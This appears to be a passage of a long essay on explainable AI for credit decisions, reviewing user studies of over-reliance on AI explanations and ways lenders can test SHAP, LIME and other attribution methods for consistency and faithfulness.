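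A better explanation is that people read closely only when they have a reason to question the suggestion. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice, and it had agreed in every trial that contained the hidden instruction. Refused loan applicants have more at stake than people paid to judge strangers, so probably fewer than 87% of them would miss an odd sentence in a letter. But an applicant who already suspects that her income is too low may still skim a list that puts income first.

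Participants were not very good at judging when to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched in 48% of cases if it was right and in 34% if it was wrong. People without AI experience who read text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them to follow the AI but barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

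Comparisons between the formats need some caution because the AI also differed. The group with highlighting took part in an earlier round, in which no model made the predictions. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and then calculated feature scores to fit them, so participants could not have learned from the highlighting how a model reached its prediction. The later round, with text and bar charts, used a real model and SHAP.

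### More explanation, more trust

Giving people more information does not necessarily make them more critical, even if all of it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model that uses only race and gender to predict who will pass the bar exam, the qualifying exam for lawyers. It predicts that Black men will fail and everybody else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that every candidate passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

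The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups, who each judged eight candidates while seeing the model's predictions. The first group saw each candidate's profile and basic information about where the model came from. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. The information shown was all true but didn't reveal which features the model used. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

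The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Its average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the first group. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group noticed problems with race or gender, and the proportion was smaller in the groups with more information. No participant fully worked out how the model made its decisions.

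The effect on ratings of fairness was weaker. Participants with more information rated the model as fairer with respect to race, but the differences for gender, overall bias and ethics were not statistically significant. The experiment provides no evidence against feature attributions because it did not include any. An accurate attribution would have ranked race and gender highest, which might have revealed the unfairness immediately. Correll and colleagues do show that a company can make an unfair model look trustworthy by presenting irrelevant facts alongside its predictions. A well-meaning designer who adds more charts could cause the same harm as fairwashing, which Goethals and colleagues described as a deliberate choice of explanation.

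Genuine explanations can also make people rely too much on a model. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people, most of them without a background in machine learning, to judge ten loan applications. Participants decided on their own first, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and decided again. One group received no explanations. The others could consult five kinds:

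- SHAP values for the application
- the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- a tool for trying out different values
- a plot of how one feature affects predictions in general
- the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction

Some participants viewed these explanations in a dashboard. Others received them through a chat with fixed options, a version of that chat that mentioned the features they had considered important, or a free conversation with a large language model.

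| Interface | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct first choice when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with fixed options | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat about the participant's own criteria | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Chat with a language model | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every interface made participants much more likely to abandon a correct decision because the AI disagreed. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, since following the AI more often also corrected some of participants' own mistakes. The people who gave up correct decisions most often also spent the longest on the study, so haste does not explain these results. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave participants an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understood the AI better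 than they did.

Participants in the chat groups had to open at least two types of explanation before continuing, so some probably saw explanations that conflicted. For example, SHAP might have ranked credit history first, while the smallest change that would reverse the decision was to the loan amount. A layperson might not recognise this as a conflict, because one explanation is a chart and the other is a sentence. Both could also be right, since they describe different things. He and colleagues did not vary how much the explanations conflicted, so their results do not show how conflict affected people's decisions.

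Their test of understanding also depends on SHAP, one of the five methods, because they compared the three features each participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking. Someone who had relied on the decision tree could lose marks for a correct observation about the model. The group that chatted with a language model scored worst, which may reflect poorer understanding or less attention to SHAP.

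### When readers see a conflict

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 laypeople which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages gave the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, and others gave Germany, so participants could see conflicting answers side by side. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated how capable the AI seemed.

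People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable and were more likely to keep their own answer. Of the 57 people whose first answer differed from every passage they then read, 54 adopted the AI's answer. Nineteen of the 57 had been right at first, and 18 of those switched to the wrong answer. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer. Some of this switching may not reflect a change of belief, because participants were answering comprehension questions about passages they had just read.

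Conflict also seemed to improve comprehension, though the evidence is less direct. Average scores were similar with and without conflict, and the benefit appeared only when Lee and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. It was present with two passages but not with three. Several participants said the differences made them stop and think about what they were reading.

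People who noticed a conflict still had to decide which passage to believe. Some chose the one that seemed more logical or fluent, or that fitted what they already knew. Others went with the majority. None of these strategies would be reliable for explanations of a loan refusal. A fluent explanation may be unfaithful to the model, and a majority is weak evidence when some of the explainers, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, work in similar ways.

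The Nobel question also differs from a loan refusal because it has a single right answer, so at least one of two conflicting passages must be wrong. Explanations A and B of the refused applicant's estimate can both be correct because they compare her with different groups. If she saw both and reasoned as she would about the Nobel question, she could wrongly conclude that the bank had made a mistake.

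Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from large language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Palod and colleagues then tested deliberate conflict by giving people arguments for and against the same answer.

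The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups. Each judged an AI's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were correct. Some participants saw the AI's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving its answer. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

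| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but in their results the full reasoning trace did so equally well. The group given two-sided arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes do serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7.3-point improvement over no explanation has a standard error of about 7 points, if the judgments are independent, and could easily be due to chance.

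The claim that the other explanations increased false trust is also doubtful. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. It was 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 40.9% for the two-sided ones.

Participants' ratings of helpfulness are stronger evidence of a problem. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher rate than for any other explanation. But a different model wrote that argument afterwards, so it did not record how the first model reached its answer. The reasoning trace, which the first model did produce itself, was rated lowest, at 56.5%. Palod and colleagues caution that such traces may not be faithful either.

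They also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw answers one at a time and trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Similarly, a refused applicant who receives a single letter sees only one explanation.

None of these experiments measured how laypeople respond to conflicting explanations of the same decision from different methods or settings. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that people who saw two lists with different leading reasons together would notice the difference and think less of the system that produced them. It is much less clear whether they would realise that both lists can be correct, or whether they would make better decisions as a result.

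Researchers could show participants explanations A and B for the same loan refusal and ask what the applicant should do to get the loan. They could also tell half of the participants that the two lists compare her with different groups of customers. If this helped them give better advice, a bank would have a reason to include it in its letters, but if it only made them distrust the bank, sending more explanations would not solve the applicant's problem.

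### What professional knowledge changes

Experts and laypeople did different tasks in these experiments, so the results do not directly show how much expertise helps. Both groups could mistake a persuasive explanation for evidence that the AI was right. The doctors preferred text explanations even though these made them worse at rejecting wrong suggestions, and laypeople gave the highest helpfulness rating to an argument that another model had written after the fact. A high satisfaction score from either group therefore does not show that an explanation helps people find mistakes.

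Professional knowledge may also let someone judge a prediction without an explanation. Palod and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked participants how familiar each problem was. With no explanation, participants judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time if they said they already knew the solution, and 46.7% of the time if they could not solve the problem. For problems they could not solve, even the most helpful type of explanation raised accuracy only to 58.9%. Knowing the subject appears to have helped more than any of the explanations, although some of the difference may arise because familiar problems are easier, and the groups were small.

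Experience with AI is a different kind of knowledge, and its benefits were less clear. In the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who had used AI before were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion (32.3% against 40.2%), but also slightly less likely to follow a right one (47.1% against 51.0%). They were more sceptical, but only a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. With bar charts, they switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). These are descriptive figures for small subgroups, so the reversal may be due to chance, but familiarity with AI did not protect people from every kind of misleading explanation.

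A layperson may also know facts about herself that the bank's experts don't. If a letter lists late payments and the applicant has never paid late, she can spot the error and ask the bank to correct its data. This knowledge doesn't help her choose between explainers, because every fact about her in explanations A and B could be true.

The knowledge that helps experts check facts can also lead them to favour explanations that match their beliefs. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to accept a wrong finding when the text contained accurate clinical information, even though that information did not establish that the finding was right. The researchers did not record what each doctor believed before seeing the AI's suggestion, so it is unclear how much the doctors were influenced by their beliefs and how much by a general tendency to trust good writing. Krishna and colleagues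 found that data scientists also sometimes choose between methods by intuition, and laypeople did something similar when they chose the passage about Nobel laureates that fitted what they already knew.

When two explanations conflict, experts may be especially prone to choosing the one that fits their beliefs, because they often have a detailed view of what the right answer should look like. Swamy interviewed 20 learning scientists about how they perceive inconsistent explanations. Interviews can reveal what experts think of inconsistency, but an experiment is needed to test whether they can set their beliefs aside when choosing between explanations.

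For example, a loan officer who has seen many borrowers default after missing payments may find explanation B more convincing because it ranks late payments above income. A colleague who worries more about low earners may prefer explanation A. Both may be right about what makes borrowers default, but neither can tell from experience which features the bank's model relied on. If each sees only the explanation she expected, neither has much reason to ask for another.

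## How consistency can be tested, and what a passed test shows

Before it sends any letters, a bank can test how much the reasons it gives applicants depend on its choice of explainer. It needs the trained model, a sample of past applications and some computing time. The test below combines parts of the experiments already described, but it scores the reasons an applicant will read instead of the full list of attributions.

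### A test for one lender

Suppose a lender refused 1,000 people last quarter and gives each of them three reasons. All results in this example are invented. The model uses 12 features, and the lender keeps the model and the applications fixed, so retraining cannot cause any differences between explanations. The test includes confident refusals as well as borderline ones, because Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than less confident ones.

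The lender then has to decide which question its letters answer, because that determines which explainers it can defend. It wants to tell applicants what separated them from other people. That rules out the plain gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, but it leaves open whom to compare them with. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the official commentary on US credit rules does not prescribe a single method. It gives two examples, one comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and the other with all applicants. The lender settles on three explainers:

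- SHAP with background rows from all applicants
- SHAP with background rows from applicants who narrowly passed
- single replacement, which swaps one feature at a time for values from all applicants and records the average change in the estimate

It should write this list down before seeing any results, or it could quietly drop whichever explainer disagrees with the others. It runs each explainer five times per applicant, drawing new background rows each time, which gives 15,000 explanations.

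The score has to compare the reasons given in the letter, so the lender checks whether the three features with the most negative attributions are the same in two runs. A feature whose attribution becomes positive drops off the list, so the score also reflects direction. Explanations A and B of the earlier applicant's refusal would pass, because their letters give the same three reasons in a different order.

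| Runs compared (invented results) | Same three reasons | Same leading reason |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all applicants, new seed | 94% | 98% |
| SHAP, narrow passes, new seed | 92% | 97% |
| Single replacement, new seed | 93% | 98% |
| SHAP and single replacement, both with all applicants | 85% | 94% |
| SHAP with all applicants and SHAP with narrow passes | 66% | 81% |
| Two different applicants, SHAP with all applicants | 22% | 41% |
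| Two random lists | 0.5% | 8% |

The last two rows are baselines for chance agreement. Twelve features give 220 possible sets of three, so random lists almost never match, and nearly any explainer's lists would match more often. Comparing lists for different applicants gives a more useful baseline, since it shows how often two lists match only because the explainer gives many people the same reasons. Hwang and colleagues used randomised reference models for a similar purpose.

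A new seed changes the reasons in 6% to 8% of pairs, and the lender can lower that rate by using more background rows. Changing the comparison group changes the reasons in 34% of pairs. Seeds account for only a small part of that 34%, so most of it would remain even with more rows.

To count applicants instead of pairs, the lender averages each explainer's five runs, which removes much of the noise without changing what the explainer estimates. All three explainers then give the same reasons for 650 of the 1,000 applicants. The other 350 would have received a different letter if the lender had used another explainer that it considers defensible. If the applicants are a random sample of the lender's refusals, the margin of error on that 35% is about three percentage points.

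The share of people whose reasons changed in any run tends to rise with the number of runs, so the two should be reported together. If an applicant's third and fourth reasons are nearly tied and 10% of runs swap them, two runs will give her different letters 18% of the time, and five runs will produce at least one mismatch 41% of the time. A lender could therefore report a lower share by running fewer seeds.

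Grouping features also affects the result. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that combines related features, such as several measures of credit history, into one reason. Swapping one feature for another in the same group then no longer changes the letter. Grouping is sensible if the applicant would treat the features as the same thing, but a lender could also make almost any explainer look consistent by using very broad groups.

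There is no obvious pass mark, so a lender that wants one should choose it in advance and consider what changes in the explanation would mean to applicants. A change from "late payments" to "missed payments" does little harm, but a change to "income" could lead an applicant to look for a second job when she should be paying off her arrears.

### Tests that researchers have proposed

The closest existing test is hyperparameter sensitivity, listed in the VXAI catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, on the website of DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence. It involves explaining the same input under different settings and measuring how similar the explanations are. An alternative is to check whether a performance score, such as fidelity, stays stable as the settings change. The catalogue also describes using the test to choose settings, by gradually adjusting a hyperparameter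 until the explanations converge.

Convergence is good evidence when the hyperparameter is a number of samples, because it suggests that little sampling error remains. It is weaker evidence when the hyperparameter is a kernel width, because the slope can be stable in two separate ranges of widths and have opposite signs in them. For the cubic function used earlier, a very narrow kernel gives a slope close to −3, and small changes in its width hardly matter. If LIME draws its copies evenly between −3 and 3, the slope is also stable for very wide kernels, because every copy gets nearly the same weight, but it is +2.4.

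Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, compares explanations of different inputs as well as repeated explanations of one input. It proposes three axioms:

- Identity: identical inputs must have identical explanations.
- Separability: different inputs must have different explanations.
- Stability: similar inputs must have similar explanations.

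To test stability when the model predicts a number, Honegger takes one input and ranks all the others by their distance from it, then ranks them again by how far their explanations are from that input's explanation. The input passes if the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is above zero, which is a lenient requirement.

Honegger applied the axioms to a boosted-tree model that predicts house prices around Seattle:

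| Test | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Houses that satisfied identity | 0 of 5,355 | 5,355 of 5,355 |
| Violations of separability in 28,670,670 comparisons | 134 | 28 |
| Houses that satisfied stability | 5,351 of 5,355 | 5,355 of 5,355 |
| Average correlation in the stability test | 0.49 | 0.70 |

LIME may be more consistent than its score of zero suggests, since any difference between two runs, however small, counts as a violation. SHAP's perfect score comes from Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, whose results did not vary between runs here. The score does not apply to Kernel SHAP with randomly drawn background rows, which gave Alice different reasons in every run. Honegger does not accept a fixed seed as a way to satisfy identity, which seems right because the seed only hides the variation.

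Separability can penalise a correct explanation. If two credit card transactions differ only in the weather and the fraud model ignores the weather, their explanations should be identical. Honegger therefore limits the axiom to models with no more degrees of freedom than they need, a condition few banks could verify.

For models that predict a class, Honegger sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes and expects each explanation to land in the cluster for its predicted class. The requirement that opposite predictions should not share an explanation makes sense if explanations show whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Without that information, "debt, income, late payments" could be an accurate list for both an approved applicant with little debt and a refused one with a lot. The requirement that everyone with the same prediction should have a similar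 explanation is harder to defend, because a bank may refuse one person for heavy debt and another for having no credit history.

Honegger's stability axiom draws on algorithmic stability, the idea that slightly different training data should produce only slightly different predictions. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also draws on this idea for a metric that uses attributions to identify which image models offer the best explanations. The same thesis found that attribution methods were good enough to reveal biases in simpler scenarios but were of little use to real users trying to understand models in complex ones. A good stability score may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation will help its reader.

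Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* compares changes in the explanation with changes in the prediction. The test assumes that if hiding part of an image changes the prediction a lot, it should also change the explanation a lot. Tan divides each image into small patches and hides random sets of them 5,000 times, recording each time how much the model's confidence changes and how closely the new heatmap correlates with the original. Tan then calculates how strongly each patch affects the prediction and the heatmap, and correlates the two effects. A second version hides groups of the network's weights instead of patches. The baseline is random explanations.

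An explainer that returns the same heatmap for every input should do badly on this test, which is an advantage over rerunning with new seeds. But a faithful explainer can also do badly. For example, a linear model has the same gradient at every input, so hiding an important feature changes the prediction but not the gradient, even though the gradient exactly describes how the model responds to each feature.

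Elangovan and Ting focus more on what researchers claim after a test. They say that calling a model's explanations "stable" without naming the explanation method is like calling a result "statistically significant" without naming the test. They want researchers either to limit the claim to one method or to report at least two with different mathematical foundations. They also want regulators to record the method before approving a medical device and to require new validation if the manufacturer changes the method.

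The record should include the background data, the sample sizes and the rule that turns attributions into stated reasons, as well as the method's name. In the lender's example, "SHAP, all applicants" and "SHAP, narrow passes" use the same method but often give different reasons. Elangovan and Ting's proposal to penalise models whose stability scores vary between methods also needs care, because a model with an equally poor score under every method would have no variance and so would receive no penalty.

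### Consistent explainers that ignore the model

An explainer that gave every refused applicant the reasons "debt, income, late payments" would be perfectly consistent across runs. The lender would notice the problem from its comparison of different applicants, because 100% of the lists would match instead of 22%. The explainer would also fail Honegger's separability test.

An explainer can pass most or all of these tests without ever querying the model. Suppose it puts the applicant's features on a common scale and returns them as "attributions". Identical applicants get identical explanations and different applicants get different ones, so it always satisfies identity and separability. Similar applicants get similar explanations, so it should almost always satisfy stability too. Honegger describes the axioms as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable, and this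 example shows that they are also far from sufficient for faithfulness.

Elangovan and Ting describe sanity checks in which Adebayo and colleagues found that some image heatmap methods behaved like edge detectors, largely regardless of the model's weights or training data. One was Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. According to Tan's summary of the work, some methods' heatmaps deteriorated little even when the model's parameters were heavily randomised. A doctor could easily find such a heatmap convincing, because the outline of a lung looks like something a pneumonia detector should use.

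A lender can run a similar check by training a second model on the same applications with the repayment outcomes shuffled. This model has learned nothing real about who repays, so if its explanations closely resemble the original model's, the explainer probably isn't describing either model. The lender could also build a small model that works in a known way, such as one that uses only debt and late payments, and check whether its explanations reflect that.

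Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. If an explainer reversed every sign, its explanations would change just as much as a correct explainer's when the model was shuffled. The error would show up only when the explanations were compared with known answers or with the model's actual behaviour.

### Faithfulness tests disagree too

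A natural next step is to measure faithfulness directly, but this requires choosing between measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues examine three widely used measures and prove that any two of them can do so. The measures are:

- Infidelity: alter some features, use the attributions to predict how much the model's score will change, and take the average squared error. Lower is better.
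- Sufficiency: keep only the features named in the explanation and measure how much the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness: remove the named features and measure how much the score falls. Higher is better.

A small invented model shows how they conflict. Its refusal score is 0.8 if an applicant has high debt, at least two late payments, or both, and low income adds 0.1. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9. Removing a problem means replacing the applicant's value with that of someone who doesn't have the problem.

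Occlusion removes one problem at a time. Either debt or late payments alone is enough to keep the score high, so occlusion assigns 0 to each, and it assigns 0.1 to income. The Shapley values are 0.4 each for debt and late payments and 0.1 for income.

| Faithfulness measure | Occlusion | Shapley | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one problem at a time | 0 | 0.11 | Occlusion |
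| Infidelity, removing all three at once | 0.64 | 0 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 0.8 | 0.1 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0.1 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness of the top two features | 0.1 | 0.8 | Shapley |

The conclusion drawn from infidelity depends on how the tester alters the features, and the conclusion drawn from comprehensiveness depends on how many features are named. The calculations involve no sampling, so none of these conflicts comes from noise.

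Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features alone leaves the claim unclear. The list might mean that the score depends on these features or that they are enough to produce the score. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a measure according to the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

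The purpose of an explanation makes a large difference in the example. Shanklin and colleagues explain that US refusal notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. If "is a woman" replaced "high debt" in the invented model, being a woman would be enough for a refusal, but Occlusion would give it 0 because the late payments would have caused a refusal anyway. By two of the five rows in the table, the explanation that hides the discrimination would be the better one. Sufficiency would expose the discrimination, so it suits this purpose better.

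It would not suit an applicant who wants to know what to change. In the original version, clearing her debt alone would leave her score at 0.9, because the late payments remain. The Shapley value of 0.4 for debt could lead her to think that clearing it alone would help, and Occlusion's value of zero could lead her to think debt doesn't matter. Neither list shows that she has to fix both.

A measure can also be biased towards the method it evaluates. Shanklin and colleagues study the Wells Fargo researchers' procedure, which compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile and states the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions. To show the procedure's assumptions, they construct a faithfulness measure that ranks all refusal letters of a given length exactly as the procedure does. A bank that used both the procedure and this measure would always find that it had chosen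 the best possible reasons, and could present that result as independent validation.

### Rebuilding the predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test explanations more directly in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they average the attributions of many training examples within ranges of each feature's values. This gives one curve per feature, such as the typical contribution of income at each income level. To predict a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and add up the contributions.

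Selbæk and Hammer score the result by R², which is 1 if it reproduces the model's predictions perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average. On 13 real datasets with four types of model, SHAP averaged 0.798 and LIME 0.540. When they shuffled the values along each curve, the scores fell to −0.416 for SHAP and −0.218 for LIME. This test of whether the score responds to a damaged explanation complements the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues, who damaged the model to see whether the explanation changed.

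Some established measures failed a similar test. Selbæk and Hammer report that infidelity failed on shuffled explanations, and that complexity and sparseness, which both measure simplicity, gave degraded explanations better scores than intact ones. The simplicity measures were not designed to detect errors, so their failure matters mainly to people who use them as general scores of quality.

Max-sensitivity measures stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four explanation methods for the same model and data by max-sensitivity and by R², which measures how well an explanation reproduces the model. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.035, so a method's stability was almost no guide to how well it reproduced the model. Max-sensitivity does not test changes to the explainer's settings, and a different kind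 of consistency might give a different result.

However, rebuilding predictions does not establish which explanation is faithful. LIME's score rose from 0.540 to 0.762 when Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be rescaled, because LIME's penalty on large coefficients shrinks its attributions. LIME therefore looks poor if the size of each contribution matters and much better if only the curve's shape does. The ranking of methods also depended on the data. SHAP beat partial dependence, which plots a model's average prediction as one feature varies, on 12 of the 13 real datasets. SHAP lost on all five artificial datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average.

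The test can also miss errors when features are correlated. If rent is exactly proportional to income and the model uses only income, a curve for rent can reproduce the predictions just as well as a curve for income, so an explanation that wrongly credits rent would get a perfect score. Because the curves average over many people, a large error in one applicant's explanation might also hardly affect the score.

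For a single letter, the bank can avoid some of these problems by querying the model directly, for example with the applicant's late payments removed. But the result does not show whether late payments should be listed second or third.

### When agreement is evidence

People often trust a result more when several methods produce it independently, which philosophers of science call an argument from robustness. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to all give the same wrong answer.

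Suppose two explainers estimate the same quantity for a model with five features, and each correctly identifies the leading feature 80% of the time. When one is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other four. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and they agree on a wrong feature 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and are right only 80% of the time.

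Related explainers probably share some mistakes. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, can both go wrong if the model behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs, so their high agreement on photographs may not confirm that either is right. Agreement alone does not show that an explanation is correct, since two edge detectors would also agree with each other. An exact calculation, or a method that fails for different reasons, would be a better check on a Kernel SHAP estimate.

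The calculation also assumed that both explainers had the same target. If the targets differ and debt still comes first by the gradient, by SHAP with all applicants and by SHAP with narrow passes, the bank has learned that debt matters under several reasonable meanings of "matters". An applicant who doesn't know which meaning the bank had in mind can rely on that finding more safely than on a single attribution, but the agreement doesn't guarantee that any of the three calculations is correct.

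If twenty accurate retrained models all rank debt as the most important feature, debt probably has a strong relationship with repayment in the data. That is useful to someone studying why people default. But the refused applicant wants to know why one particular model rejected her application, and agreement from nineteen models that weren't used to assess it doesn't explain that.

Finally, some agreement follows from arithmetic. SHAP attributions for a given prediction and background always have the same total, so checking the total does not test how SHAP divided it among the features. Selbæk and Hammer found that one tempting way to rebuild predictions from SHAP attributions used only these totals, so fabricated attributions with the same totals would have received the same score.

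### Remedies

Averaging several runs of one explainer is the easiest remedy to justify, because the average estimates the same quantity as each run but with less noise. For example, five SHAP runs that use 100 background rows each contain about as much information as one run that uses 500.

Averaging different explainers is harder to interpret. Explanations A and B could come from the same linear model with different backgrounds, and in that case their average has a clear meaning:

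| Feature | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.275 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Late payments | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.175 |
| Loan size | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.035 |
| Account age | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.015 |

The averaged attributions compare the applicant with a mixed group, half from each background. They start from 0.73 and sum to −0.53, so they still lead to her estimate of 0.20. The conflict remains, because the bank has only chosen a third comparison group, which somebody still has to justify. Averaging a gradient with a Shapley value would be worse, because the result would mix a rate of change with a contribution and might have no clear meaning.

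Elangovan and Ting mention AGREE, a framework that weights attributions by each explainer's confidence. Any such weighting needs its own check, because an explainer can assign high confidence to a wrong attribution. If the weights instead rewarded agreement, three similar methods could outweigh a fourth that had detected a real effect the others missed.

A bank could also train the model so that explainers agree about it. Elangovan and Ting cite Schwarzschild and colleagues, who made consensus between explainers a training objective. If this training removes unnecessary curves and interactions from the model, it removes some of the causes of disagreement, and the explanations may then accurately describe a simpler model.

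But methods can disagree even on a linear model. In the earlier example, the gradient and Gradient × Input ranked income and late payments in opposite orders. To make these rankings match for that applicant, training would have to change the weights. This could change who gets a loan, and disagreement between explainers is a poor reason to refuse someone.

The bank would therefore have to compare the new model's accuracy and decisions with the old one's. It should also test agreement with an explainer that it left out of training, since the model might have learned to produce agreement only among the explainers used in training. Accuracy does not have to fall. When Fel trained image models to imitate human explanations, their accuracy rose. However, agreement with people makes an explanation more plausible, not necessarily more faithful to the model.

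Reporting a range is more honest than hiding the disagreement, but the bank has to say what the range covers. A range over seeds shows sampling error around one target. The values −0.20 and −0.06 for the applicant's income are answers to two different questions, so the truth does not lie between them. A letter could leave out the numbers and say, "Your debt was the main reason. Your income mattered more when we compared you with all applicants, and your late payments mattered more when we compared you with people we narrowly approved." A user study would be needed to find out whether applicants understand this.

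The lender in the example could also state only the reasons that every defensible explainer ranks in the top three. All three reasons would remain for 650 people, but some of the other 350 might get only one or two. A true principal reason could be dropped because a single explainer ranked it fourth, so a lender that has to disclose every principal reason could not safely use this rule on its own.

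If the lender fixes the explanation method, settings and seed in advance, it cannot pick whichever explanation suits it. But repeated runs will then give identical explanations, so a test that used only the approved settings would show perfect consistency. The lender should therefore test the alternatives before it fixes its choice, publish the result and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

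The most thorough remedy is to use a model that people can read directly. Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that this may reduce accuracy only slightly. Across their classification datasets, the complex models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, which sums one curve per feature, and 0.883 for a linear model. None of these datasets concerned lending (Selbæk and Hammer left out German Credit because most of its columns have only two values), so a bank would have to repeat the comparison on its own data.

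A readable model shows exactly what it computes, but people can still disagree about which feature mattered most. Honegger gives the example of a model that predicts a student's exam score as 10 + 1.5 × hours of preparation + 5 × mood, where mood ranges from 0 to 5. For a student who prepared for 40 hours and has a mood of 4, the model predicts a score of 90. Mood has the larger weight, but preparation contributed 60 points and mood only 20. Compared with a student who prepared for 38 hours and had a mood of 2, the extra preparation added 3 points and the better mood added 10.

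The student can check all of these statements by hand and work out what five more hours would do. A refused applicant could do the same with a short table of points for debt, income and late payments. The bank would still have to tell the applicant whose points it had compared with hers before calling any one factor the main reason for the refusal.
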